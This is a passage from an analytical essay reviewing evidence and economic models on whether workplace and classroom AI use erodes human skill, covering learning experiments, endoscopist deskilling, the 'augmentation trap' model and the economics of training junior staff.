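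Liu and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and ran a second experiment with 667 people, whom they tested on easy fractions beforehand. This time they dropped about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The AI group got 71% of answers right, against 77% for the other group, which was a smaller gap than in the first experiment. The AI group also skipped 10% of problems against 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions, and the gaps were wider. The AI group got 76% right against 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%. The evidence for worse answers is therefore fairly good, while the evidence for reduced persistence is mixed.

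Lower effort probably explains part of the result. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so they lost nothing by skipping. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the start, while people who worked alone scored about the same. People are unlikely to forget how to divide fractions in a quarter of an hour, but they may well find it more tedious after a run of instant answers. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. This would do little harm if it wore off overnight, but nobody knows whether it does, because the researchers tested people only once, immediately afterwards.

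In the same experiment, people who said they had asked the chatbot for hints solved 76% of the final problems, close to the 77% solved by people who never had a chatbot. Those who said they had asked for answers solved 65%. These results don't show that hints are harmless, because the people who asked for them may have been abler or more motivated to begin with. This was probably true of those who said they had ignored the chatbot. They solved 89%, and having a chatbot without using it should not make anyone better at fractions.

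Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to get around this problem by varying how many points people lost for getting help. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles about putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some people could get hints from a simulated AI, each revealing where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint reduced the score by either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

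All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and last phases, people who could not buy hints gained 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive hints gained 1.66, and those with cheap hints gained 1.32. The difference between cheap hints and none passes only a lenient statistical test. By the end the groups were equally accurate, but people offered cheap hints took 112 seconds a puzzle, while people offered none took 92. If the difference is real, cheap help slowed learning without taking away any existing skill. The number of hints people bought did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent thinking before asking predicted it slightly, but Wu and colleagues did not control that share.

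### When unaided performance improves

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect among 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. In each time slot, students in one computer room could use AI and those in another could not. Those with AI access scored 63.5% on an unaided test straight afterwards, against 56.3% for the others. A week later they were still ahead, by 53.9% to 50.0%, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

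Cheating may account for some of the first result. Students who were allowed to use AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the effect nearly in half. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The tests also measured knowledge of a topic rather than a skill such as drafting or diagnosis.

The students in Contractor and Reyes's study wrote a second essay without AI a week later, and graders gave somewhat higher ratings to those who had used AI earlier. This is hard to reconcile with *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues, which suggested that writing essays with AI reduces mental engagement and weakens later unaided work. Liu and colleagues cite that study's small sample as a limitation, and low engagement is also only indirect evidence about ability. Contractor and Reyes's result deserves more weight because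 they had a larger sample and a delayed test, although their finding on essays could also be due to chance.

Several experiments have found that AI helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But many experiments in this field use chatbots adapted for teaching, so the average may not apply to ordinary chatbots. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) describes another trial, which replaced traditional homework with GPT-4 sessions in four high-school classes. Learning did not suffer, and one group learned significantly more.

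An unrestricted chatbot helped the American students and harmed the Turkish ones, probably because they used it differently. The Turkish students could copy answers to a list of problems, while the Americans had to understand an unfamiliar subject. Of the Americans who used AI, 61% used it purely as a tutor, mainly to have concepts explained, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them. The students in this last group handed in excellent essays on the first day but had lost their advantage a week later. There were fewer than ten of them, so this is only suggestive.

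Better evidence comes from experiments in which everyone uses the same AI but a random subset is steered towards one way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, which steered people with written advice, compulsory note-taking, structured sequences of prompts or chatbots that withheld answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, a guard-railed tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam marks.

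These experiments compare AI with guardrails to free use of AI, rather than to no AI. The Turkish school is one of the four successes, with a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but that gain only offset the harm from free use and left students level with classmates who had used books.

Few experiments have tested people on their actual jobs. Contractor and Reyes mention one by Autor and colleagues (2026) that resembles the case of the two law firms. In it, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones, possibly because senior lawyers know enough to learn from a good draft.

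### Have endoscopists lost skill?

Experienced doctors are a good group in which to look for deskilling because they already have the skill. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which endoscopists' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists carried out 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres adopted an AI detection system, and 648 without it in the three months after (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

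A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Sánchez mentions the season, longer-term trends and the mix of patients. That mix is a particular concern if, once the system arrived, doctors left it off for patients who seemed unlikely to have adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

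| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate was significantly different before and after.

The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and followed doctors for longer, but it does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and small growths account for much of the increase in detection with AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If a doctor had stopped noticing tiny growths, the Norwegian figures might not show it.

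The trial is even weaker evidence on whether AI slows learning. The less experienced doctors had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand, so they might have improved over the next two years anyway. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether they improved as much as they would have without it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. On this evidence, deskilling among doctors is possible but unproven.

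Doctors can also do worse while they are using AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers had not lost skill, since they did better on the same cases unaided, but they seem to have searched less carefully when no prompt appeared. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary practice would be smaller.

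### Why short studies cannot show lasting loss

Most of these experiments lasted 15 to 90 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so the measured effect can be larger or smaller than the lasting one. People who have just practised by hand may be warmed up, and their lead could be gone by the next day. A small loss could also compound over years of daily use, because a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra.

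Some randomised trials have gone beyond a single session, including Vanzo's on homework, but the studies that followed people for years were not randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes the largest of these, in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The method relies on pupils having started to use AI at different times, and it gives the right answer only if users and non-users would otherwise have progressed alike. That assumption would fail if pupils turned to AI because they had begun to struggle. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users who spent as long on it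 as non-users did equally well in exams.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, slower improvement was associated with a pattern in their practice records that appears to indicate AI use. There was no such association among users on the rosters for elite contests that ban AI. Perhaps elite programmers use AI better, or perhaps the contests select people who would improve anyway.

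Aviation offers the strongest precedent for deskilling. Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues which found that pilots in automated cockpits lose skills they rarely practise, especially mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. There is no comparable evidence for AI at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage data cover enormous numbers of people but do not show what those people can do without AI, while experiments measure this for only a few.

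Trattner sets out what a study of lasting effects needs: a delay before the final test, new problems, no AI during the test, and a clear statement of what AI use is being compared with. The comparison matters a great deal. Suppose associates who have practised with AI for a year score 80 on a drafting test with the tool and 60 without it (the figures are invented). The 20-point gap measures how useful the tool is, and Trattner warns against reading it as lost skill. Now suppose that, six months later, associates who practised by hand score 70 on an unaided test, those who practised with AI score 60, and those who did not practise score 55. In that case, practising with AI taught the associates something, but less than drafting by hand would have.

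For the two law firms, a good study would randomly assign new associates to draft by hand, to draft first and then consult the tool, or to correct the tool's drafts. It would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so it would have to include many firms. After a year, and again six months later, everyone would draft new contracts without AI and earn a bonus for accuracy, to rule out low effort as an explanation. Everyone would then spend a month drafting by hand, to test whether any loss of skill is easily reversed.

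To test for deskilling, the researchers would repeat the exercise with experienced lawyers, some of whom would keep doing part of their work without AI. None of the studies described here combines all these features. Even if one did, the tool it tested would be out of date by the time the results appeared.

### Which uses of AI deserve concern

The best-supported worry is that beginners learn less when they let AI produce the work they are supposed to learn from. The Turkish experiment shows this directly, and most of the experiments that steered people towards other uses are consistent with it. The harm to learning in a single session is modest but fairly well established. It likely adds up over years, given the Chinese data, but this is not proven.

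The danger is greater when beginners also spend less time on the task. The American undergraduates had 35 minutes and little else to do, so they mostly used the time AI saved them on writing to read. An associate who has two hours to finish a writ cannot do that. The undergraduates' good results are therefore weak evidence about workplaces under competitive pressure, as are results from other experiments that fix the time available.

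The evidence that experienced people lose skill when they stop practising altogether is weaker. The evidence from pilots makes this plausible, but the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. There is less reason to worry about people who try a problem first and then ask for a hint or an explanation, even if they ask often.

P1 therefore holds for some uses of AI, at least in the short run. But the Turkish results are a problem for the rest of the race argument, because the chatbot that protected learning also produced the higher practice scores. If the same were true at work, a firm could protect its associates' skills without falling behind its rival, and P3 would fail. It may well not be true at work, because teachers had given the guard-railed chatbot the solution to every problem in advance, whereas a law firm uses its AI tool to draft contracts that nobody has written yet.

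## Managers with short planning horizons

P2, the premise that whoever decides bears only part of the loss, can hold even for a firm with no rivals. Suppose the two law firms merge and have no other competitors, and the managing partner will retire in three years. Handing first drafts to the AI tool raises profits immediately, but much of the loss of skill comes after the partner has left, when the associates still have decades of work ahead. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where such a decision leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without AI.

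### How output and skill change

In their model, u is the share of the work for which a person uses AI. S now stands for the person's skill, which is also what he or she would produce in a year without AI. Output per year is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The first term is unaided work. The second is work with AI, and it depends on three numbers:

- **α** is what the AI adds alone, whoever is using it. It is high for drafting reports from a template.
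- **β** is what the AI adds through the worker's judgement. It is high for advice on a client's strategy, where a veteran knows what to ask.
- **γ** makes each further increase in AI use less valuable, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

α and β describe a way of using AI rather than a product. If associates must write their own analysis before they see the tool's draft, α falls and β rises, although the tool is the same.

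A person's skill S changes each year by κ[S̄(1 − u) − S], where S̄ is their full skill, u is the share of their work done with AI, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill therefore moves towards S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half their full skill.

The decision-maker chooses the level of AI use, u, to maximise future output, discounted at a rate r. Because AI raises output immediately but erodes skill over years, a higher r leads to more AI use.

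### An informed trade and a trap

Let α, β, γ and full skill all equal 1, and let κ equal 0.3. Output then simplifies to S + u(1 − u). A small increase in AI use adds 1 − 2u to output now, per unit of extra use, and eventually lowers skill by one unit. The loss arrives gradually, so the decision-maker counts only κ/(r + κ) of it. The best choice balances the two:

1 − 2u = κ/(r + κ), which gives u = r/[2(r + κ)].

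A worker with a discount rate of 10% uses AI for 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, of the work. Output jumps to 1 + 0.125 × 0.875, or about 1.11. Skill then declines towards 0.875, and output settles at 0.984, which is less than the worker produced before using AI.

The worker still gains overall. At a discount rate of 10%, producing 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.1, or 10. The value with AI has three parts:

- The skill that remains is worth 0.875/0.1 = 8.750.
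- The other 0.125 of skill fades at 30% a year and is worth 0.125/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.313.
- The AI's contribution is worth 0.109/0.1 = 1.094.

These add up to about 10.16. The worker has accepted lower output later in return for higher output now. A fully informed worker who chooses alone cannot fall into the trap, because they could always have chosen to use no AI.

Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 33% to represent a manager with a three-year tenure. If that manager decides, the same formula gives 26%. The manager values the arrangement at 3.24, compared with 3.03 without AI. The worker, who still discounts at 10%, gets 7.381 + 0.655 + 1.933, or about 9.97.

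| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work using AI | 0% | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output at the start | 1 | 1.109 | 1.193 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Lifetime value to the worker | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

Long-run output falls in both cases, but only the second is a trap, because the worker ends up below 10. This happens when AI use exceeds 25%, twice what the worker would choose, and only a manager with a discount rate above 30% would choose that much. Output takes four and a half years to drop below its old level, and a manager with a three-year tenure has left by then.

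A patient manager can also cause the trap by ignoring what a skill is worth to the worker outside the job. A programmer may value being able to code for side projects, or for its own sake. In the example, a manager who shares the worker's 10% discount rate would set AI use at 12.5%. This would leave the worker worse off if each unit of skill had an extra private value of more than about 0.17 a year. Caosun and Aral argue that workers who value their skill highly will resist such a policy, and that those who could work elsewhere can resist more effectively. That is plausible, but the equations do not include bargaining.

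### Experts and dependants

When β equals 1, everyone uses AI equally. When β is above 1, skilled workers use AI more, lose some skill as a result, and then use AI less, so people with the same potential end up alike. When β is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most from AI and use it most. They then lose skill, which gives them a reason to use AI even more.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with β = 0.3, α = 2.5, γ = 1, κ = 0.1 and a full skill of 5. If workers care only about today's output, they use AI for a share (2.5 − 0.7S)/2 of the work, where S is their skill. Someone with a skill of 2 uses it for 55%. Doing the other 45% is enough practice to support a skill of 2.25, so this worker improves, uses less AI and eventually reaches 5 without it. Someone with a skill of 1.5 uses AI for 72.5% of the work, which leaves only enough practice to support a skill of 1.375. This worker gets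 worse, relies on AI more and eventually loses all skill, producing 1.5 a year by passing on what the AI provides. The threshold between these two outcomes is a skill of about 1.67.

The paper gives that dividing line for a discount rate of 10%, but it is correct only for someone who ignores the future. At 10%, practising without AI is worth 25 over a lifetime even to a complete beginner, while handing everything over to AI is worth 15, so no one that patient would let their skill fall to zero. At the three-year manager's rate of 33%, handing everything over is worth 4.5 and practising is worth 3.5. In this example, then, beginners become dependent on AI only when the planning horizon is short.

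This is a reason for a law firm to let new associates build some skill before they get the tool. A firm can roughly estimate β by seeing who uses the tool most. If partners use it more than first-year associates on the same kind of task, the tool probably helps experts more than novices.

To check the model, Caosun and Aral estimated β from how much judgement an occupation requires and compared the estimates with published experiments. The estimates correctly separated three studies in which AI helped weaker workers more from two in which it helped stronger workers more. Five studies is a small sample, and the comparison tests only who gains at first, not whether anyone's skill later declines.

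### How fragile is the trap?

The worker in the example loses only 0.3% of lifetime value, so modest changes to the assumptions can remove the loss.

The model assumes that all AI use displaces practice and that practice is the only way to gain or regain skill. The experiments on learning showed that this assumption fits hints and explanations poorly. The model also treats every task as equally instructive, although the tasks people delegate first may be the ones that teach them least. If delegation reduced skill by half as much, the manager would raise AI use to 38%, and the worker would still be better off, at about 10.9.

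The trap also requires the policy to outlast the manager, which happens in the example only because each manager's successor is just as impatient. If the worker instead regained control after three years, cut back and recovered some skill, the lifetime value would be about 10.11.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the AI never improves. With the other numbers unchanged, the trap disappears once α exceeds about 1.02, and above 1.25 a worker who chooses alone produces more even in the long run. Since AI has been improving quickly, a deployment might not stay in the harmful range for long. But β may fall over time if people stop checking the AI's output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers (Lee et al., 2025) in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is consistent with the worry, though the survey cannot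 show that confidence reduced critical thinking.

The model also leaves out new skills. An associate who drafts less may get better at spotting errors in drafts or at planning a case. In the example, new abilities worth 0.3% of the worker's original output a year would make up for the loss.

The model understates the harm because it measures the worker's welfare by output, as if employees kept everything they produced. If workers were paid for their unaided skill and the firm kept whatever the AI added, the worker under the impatient manager would get 8.04 instead of 10. How much AI harms workers may therefore depend more on who gets the extra output than on how fast skills fade.

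### Do managers sacrifice the future?

Many executives admit that they would put short-term earnings ahead of long-term value. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies. To avoid missing an earnings target, 80% said they might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Most (78%) would give up some value to make earnings smoother from year to year.

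The survey also asked about a project that would return 16% when the company's cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if earnings would still match analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would push earnings ten cents a share below them. One finance chief said in an interview that the company had let trained staff go to hit a target, although this might not pay in the long run. Training is easy to cut for this purpose because firms count it as a cost in the year they pay for it.

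Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and what they say about a hypothetical quarter may differ from what they do. Most also thought sacrificing value was the lesser evil, because missing a target can badly damage the share price. Still, people rarely exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money, so the answers are good evidence that companies give up value to meet targets, though they don't show how much.

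One way to test for short-termism is to compare listed companies with private ones, whose owners can usually watch managers closely and have no daily share price to protect. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist did this for American firms from 2001 to 2011 in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*. Private firms invested more than listed firms of similar size in the same industry, and responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, private firms invested nearly 10% of their assets a year and listed firms 4%. The difference in responsiveness was larger where share prices reacted strongly to earnings news, and it vanished where they did not react. Short-termism would produce this pattern, which is harder to explain by lazy management.

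Tax records, however, suggest that listed firms invest no less than private ones. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of American corporations and found that the two groups invested similarly in physical capital, but listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than comparable private firms. An earlier account of this work, *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that the share of firms' investment budgets spent on research rose by 17 percentage points after they listed. Companies may list because they are about to expand their research, so listing may not have caused the increase.

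A private firm can be patient and still be unable to afford a long-term investment. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed companies did. When drilling required a lot of capital, the private firms sold the projects to listed companies.

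The tax study probably deserves the most weight on skills, because research spending goes mostly on skilled people's wages and so is closer to training than spending on buildings or machines is. Its results make it unlikely that stock markets generally stop firms from investing in expertise. They are compatible with the survey, since a company can spend heavily on research in most years and cut back when it is about to miss a target. None of these comparisons measured training itself.

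### Does competition shorten horizons?

Even where short-termism is real, the pressure need not come from rival firms. Graham and colleagues surveyed executives of listed companies, and more than 80% said that meeting targets supports the share price, while 77% pointed to managers' reputations. In Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal says that finance chiefs are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs". This pressure comes from investors and future employers, so the managers of a listed monopolist would face it too.

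Private companies face similar pressure from lenders. The survey included 46 of them, and 86% said they might cut discretionary spending to hit a target, a slightly higher share than among listed companies. About 70% said meeting targets helps them avoid breaking their loan terms, compared with 27% of listed companies.

The most direct evidence on competition weakens the race argument. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collects the discount rates that about 3,000 large firms mentioned in calls with analysts. These rates averaged 3 percentage points above the firms' cost of capital, and the gap was larger at firms that faced little competition. A likely reason is that a firm with market power can turn down good long-term projects and remain profitable, while a firm with strong rivals cannot.

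This is a correlation, and it concerns company investment rules rather than the planning horizon of the manager who decides how associates use AI. Gormsen and Huber also found larger gaps at firms with financial constraints or unusual risks, and fierce competition could cause both. A firm with a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year has reason to raise its discount rate from 10% to about 20%. In the worked example, that would increase AI use from 12.5% to 20%.

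The company-wide gaps are smaller than this. Adding 3 points to a discount rate of 10% raises AI use only to about 15%, well below the 25% at which the trap begins. But the threshold depends heavily on the worker's patience. If the worker discounts at 5%, any manager with a discount rate above 12% would cause the trap, and many ordinary companies might have such managers.

If short horizons are the problem, a firm can address it alone. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how their staff's skills develop over several years, much as companies already make executives wait for their shares. This would help at the merged law firm with the retiring partner. If the firm had a rival, it would also make restraint easier to sustain, because patient firms have more to lose from retaliation, but it would not win back a client who wants a contract the same day.

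Caosun and Aral also propose randomly assigning some managers to short-term bonuses and others to multi-year targets, and measuring AI use and workers' unaided skill. Running the experiment in industries with many rivals and in those with few would help separate the effects of short planning horizons from those of competition. If longer targets protected skill only where rivals were few, competition would be limiting what patient managers can do.

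## Portable skills and the training of beginners

Even a patient firm may refuse to train people who can leave. Drafting contracts is a portable skill, so a law firm that spends five years teaching an associate may then lose that associate to a rival. P2 can therefore hold even if no manager is short-sighted, but in this case only if another employer could hire the trained worker.

Whether the result is too little training depends on who pays for it. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, concluded that trainees pay for fully portable skills, since they also collect the return. They do so by accepting a lower wage:

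wage during training = what the trainee could otherwise produce − cost of the training.

Suppose a new associate could do £60,000 of useful work in a year, and a year of drafting lessons costs £20,000 in partners' time and slower work (the sums are invented). The firm pays the associate £40,000 that year. From then on the associate can produce £90,000 a year, there or at a rival firm, and is paid that much. The associate has given up £20,000 in wages for an extra £30,000 a year, and the firm loses nothing if a rival poaches them.

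Retellings of Becker often leave out that trainees can pay for general training themselves. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes the problem as firms refusing to pay for general training because rivals could hire the people they trained. But a firm's refusal stops the training only when trainees cannot afford it. Becker noted that some trainees' incomes might even be negative, and few people can live on that or borrow against skills they do not yet have.

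### Why employers sometimes pay

In practice, employers seem to bear part of the cost. If Becker were entirely right, a recruit's pay would rise as fast as their output net of training costs. *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* (1988) looked at American jobs whose skills were reportedly useful at other firms. In the first two years, net output grew four to five times as fast as pay. Some of the skills were less portable than reported, but this explained only part of the difference.

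In *Why Do Firms Train?*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1998) explain this by noting that a firm learns how able its own associates are, while rival employers have to guess. Suppose training raises an associate's output by £30,000 a year at either firm, but the rival would pay only £18,000 more because it is unsure of the associate's ability. The first firm can keep the associate by matching that offer. It then gains £12,000 a year and recovers £20,000 of training costs in under two years.

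The arrangement depends on how many people leave. If few do, rivals may suspect that their employers were happy to lose them, and offer them little. If many leave for ordinary reasons, rivals offer more and employers keep less of the return on training. Acemoglu and Pischke's model can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with few departures and much training, the other with many departures and little training. As in a stag hunt, an industry may be stuck in the worse outcome even though the better one would also sustain itself.

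Unions and minimum wages, like hidden ability, can lead firms to pay for training in portable skills. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1997) shows that firms may do so when pay rises more slowly than output as workers become more skilled. It suggests that this may lead to more employer-funded training in Europe and Japan than in the United States. But a minimum wage also stops trainees from paying for their own training by accepting very low wages, so it could either increase or reduce training overall.

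### When AI does the work that paid for training

Beginners' routine work has long funded their training. Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the associate's salary and the cost of teaching them.

Now suppose an AI tool can do most of this work, so that the new associate adds only £10,000 a year to the firm's output. Training still costs £20,000. By Becker's formula the wage would be −£10,000, so the associate would have to pay the firm and live on savings. The training might still be an excellent investment, but many associates could not afford it.

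If only one firm employed lawyers, it could pay to train its associates and recover the money later, because they would have nowhere else to go. Competition for staff is therefore part of the cause, so two firms could have the problem even if they never bid for the same client.

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) models a senior who teaches a junior in exchange for work. The junior has no money and, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the senior stretches out the training to get more work in return. AI raises the minimum a junior must know to be useful, because a junior who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer. It may also make a fully trained junior more productive.

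The model's "expertise leverage ratio" divides the output of a fully trained graduate by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Garicano and Rayo have also defined the ratio as a graduate's output with AI divided by AI's output alone. If a trained lawyer using AI brings in £300,000 a year and the AI would bring in £100,000 alone, the ratio is 3.

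A simplified version of the bargain shows how e can arise. Let a fully trained lawyer produce Y a year, and let r be the discount rate. The junior works unpaid for n years, learning gradually, and could leave at any point to earn whatever their current skill is worth. To keep the junior, the senior has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. The fastest teaching that achieves this makes the junior's output grow at the rate r, from Ye^(−rn) at the start to Y at the end. Discounted to the start, the senior's total gain is

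n × Ye^(−rn),

which is largest when n = 1/r. The junior then starts with an output of Y/e, having learned that much at the outset. At a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years.

If AI alone produces less than Y/e, the bargain does not change, because the junior already starts above the AI's level. If AI produces more, the senior must first teach the junior enough to outproduce it, which leaves less knowledge to trade for the junior's work. When Y is twice the AI's output, training shrinks to 6.9 years and the senior gains 6% less than without AI. When Y is 1.2 times the AI's output, training lasts 1.8 years and the gain is 59% smaller, which may no longer cover the cost of taking on a beginner.

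These losses are calculated for the case where AI leaves Y unchanged. If AI doubled Y, a senior with a ratio of 2 would gain almost twice as much as before. A ratio below e therefore removes the guarantee, but training may still continue.

### Does the market automate too much beginners' work?

When an employer stops training juniors, people other than the employer and the juniors may lose too, because the juniors would one day have taught others. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how skills pass between generations in this way. In the model, everyone spends the first half of their career as a novice and the second half as an expert. Experts give routine tasks either to novices or to machines, and novices meet experts by doing these tasks. A novice ends up as skilled as the best expert they met, or better if they have a good enough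 idea of their own. Cheaper machines raise experts' incomes immediately, but the next generation meets fewer experts and learns less.

Ide shows that a competitive market automates more of this work than would be best for society. Either of two obstacles is enough to cause this, and neither is poaching. First, novices would pay to do some of the automated work if they had the money, but wages cannot fall below zero. Second, novices cannot tell beforehand which experts are worth learning from, so the best experts cannot charge more for their knowledge.

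The effect on yearly growth in output per person, in percentage points, is

loss = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − ax^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

Here a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. Ide sets the other values as follows:

- **g**, growth before AI, is 2% a year.
- **x**, the share of growth that comes from passing on know-how rather than from new ideas, is 65%.
- **θ**, which measures how widely experts' skills vary, is 0.5.
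- **T**, the length of each half of a career, is 20 years.

With a = 5%, the term ax^(1/θ) is 0.05 × 0.65², or about 0.021, and the loss is 0.05 points a year. The table also shows the lowest and highest results when Ide varies x and θ.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Loss of yearly growth (points) | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01–0.08 |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.02–0.26 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.04–0.54 |

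Small yearly losses add up. Ide combines the 30% case with another forecast, in which AI raises productivity once, by 7%. The losses cancel that gain by 2055, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI. If the junior jobs return after 20 years, however, output ends up only 0.01% below the path without AI.

Ide offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and several of the inputs are shaky. The value of x, for example, comes from two estimates of how much growth rich countries owe to technology from abroad. Ide takes the midpoint and doubles it, on the assumption that know-how passed on at home matters as much. The formula also treats every entry-level task as equally instructive and leaves out new ideas that AI produces or helps people produce. But 30% is not an upper limit. If AI took over all entry-level tasks, the same formula would cut growth by 1.4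 percentage points, from 2% to 0.6%.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) identifies an externality that arises with many small firms. Workers' learning depends on how much work all the firms in their industry leave to them, and each firm ignores its own tiny effect on the total. An associate could offer to accept lower pay in return for more practice, but one person's offer would not change what a firm automates for its whole staff.

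If learning on the job matters enough in this model, the same economy can settle into a state with much learning or one with little. Cheaper AI makes people better off in the high-learning state, because it helps managers create new kinds of work for beginners, and worse off in the low-learning state. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so workers bear nearly all the loss from ending up in the worse one. There would be almost no underinvestment from the standpoint of firms' joint interest, so firms would have little reason to ask for a common rule.

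### Competing for staff by teaching them

Competition for staff can also work in the opposite direction. If associates care about their future careers, a firm that teaches them more can hire better people. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai model this with two identical firms that pay the same market wage for a given level of skill. Each firm decides how much work to route through its staff when AI would do it better. Workers then choose a firm based partly on what they will learn there and partly on private reasons, such as its location.

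In the last period of the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave has no reason to invest in their skill, so it gives the AI as much of the work as it can. A firm whose workers can leave may still keep them practising, because this helps it attract workers. The benefit to the firm is inversely proportional to the weight that workers put on private reasons for choosing an employer. If the benefit exceeds the output lost by not giving the work to AI, competition preserves skill that workers would have lost under a sole employer.

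Training in the earlier period also pays off later, and a rival can collect part of that return. Singh, Ghosh and Dai prove that when workers respond weakly to what a job teaches, and under some further conditions, firms with mobile workers invest no more in training than a sole employer would, and usually less. In one numerical example, one firm ends up keeping its workers fully involved and the other does not involve them at all. The firm that does not involve its workers earns more, 7.732 per worker against 7.465, because some of the workers its rival trained move to it. The rival would still earn less if it gave up training.

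Competition for staff therefore helps most when workers can see which employer will teach them more and are willing to move for it. A sole employer would invest most in its weakest workers, because they need the most improvement to take over when the AI fails. If workers can change jobs, employers shift that investment towards people who are nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output less and extra skill raises their market value more. A fourth-year associate might then get more practice, and a first-year associate less.

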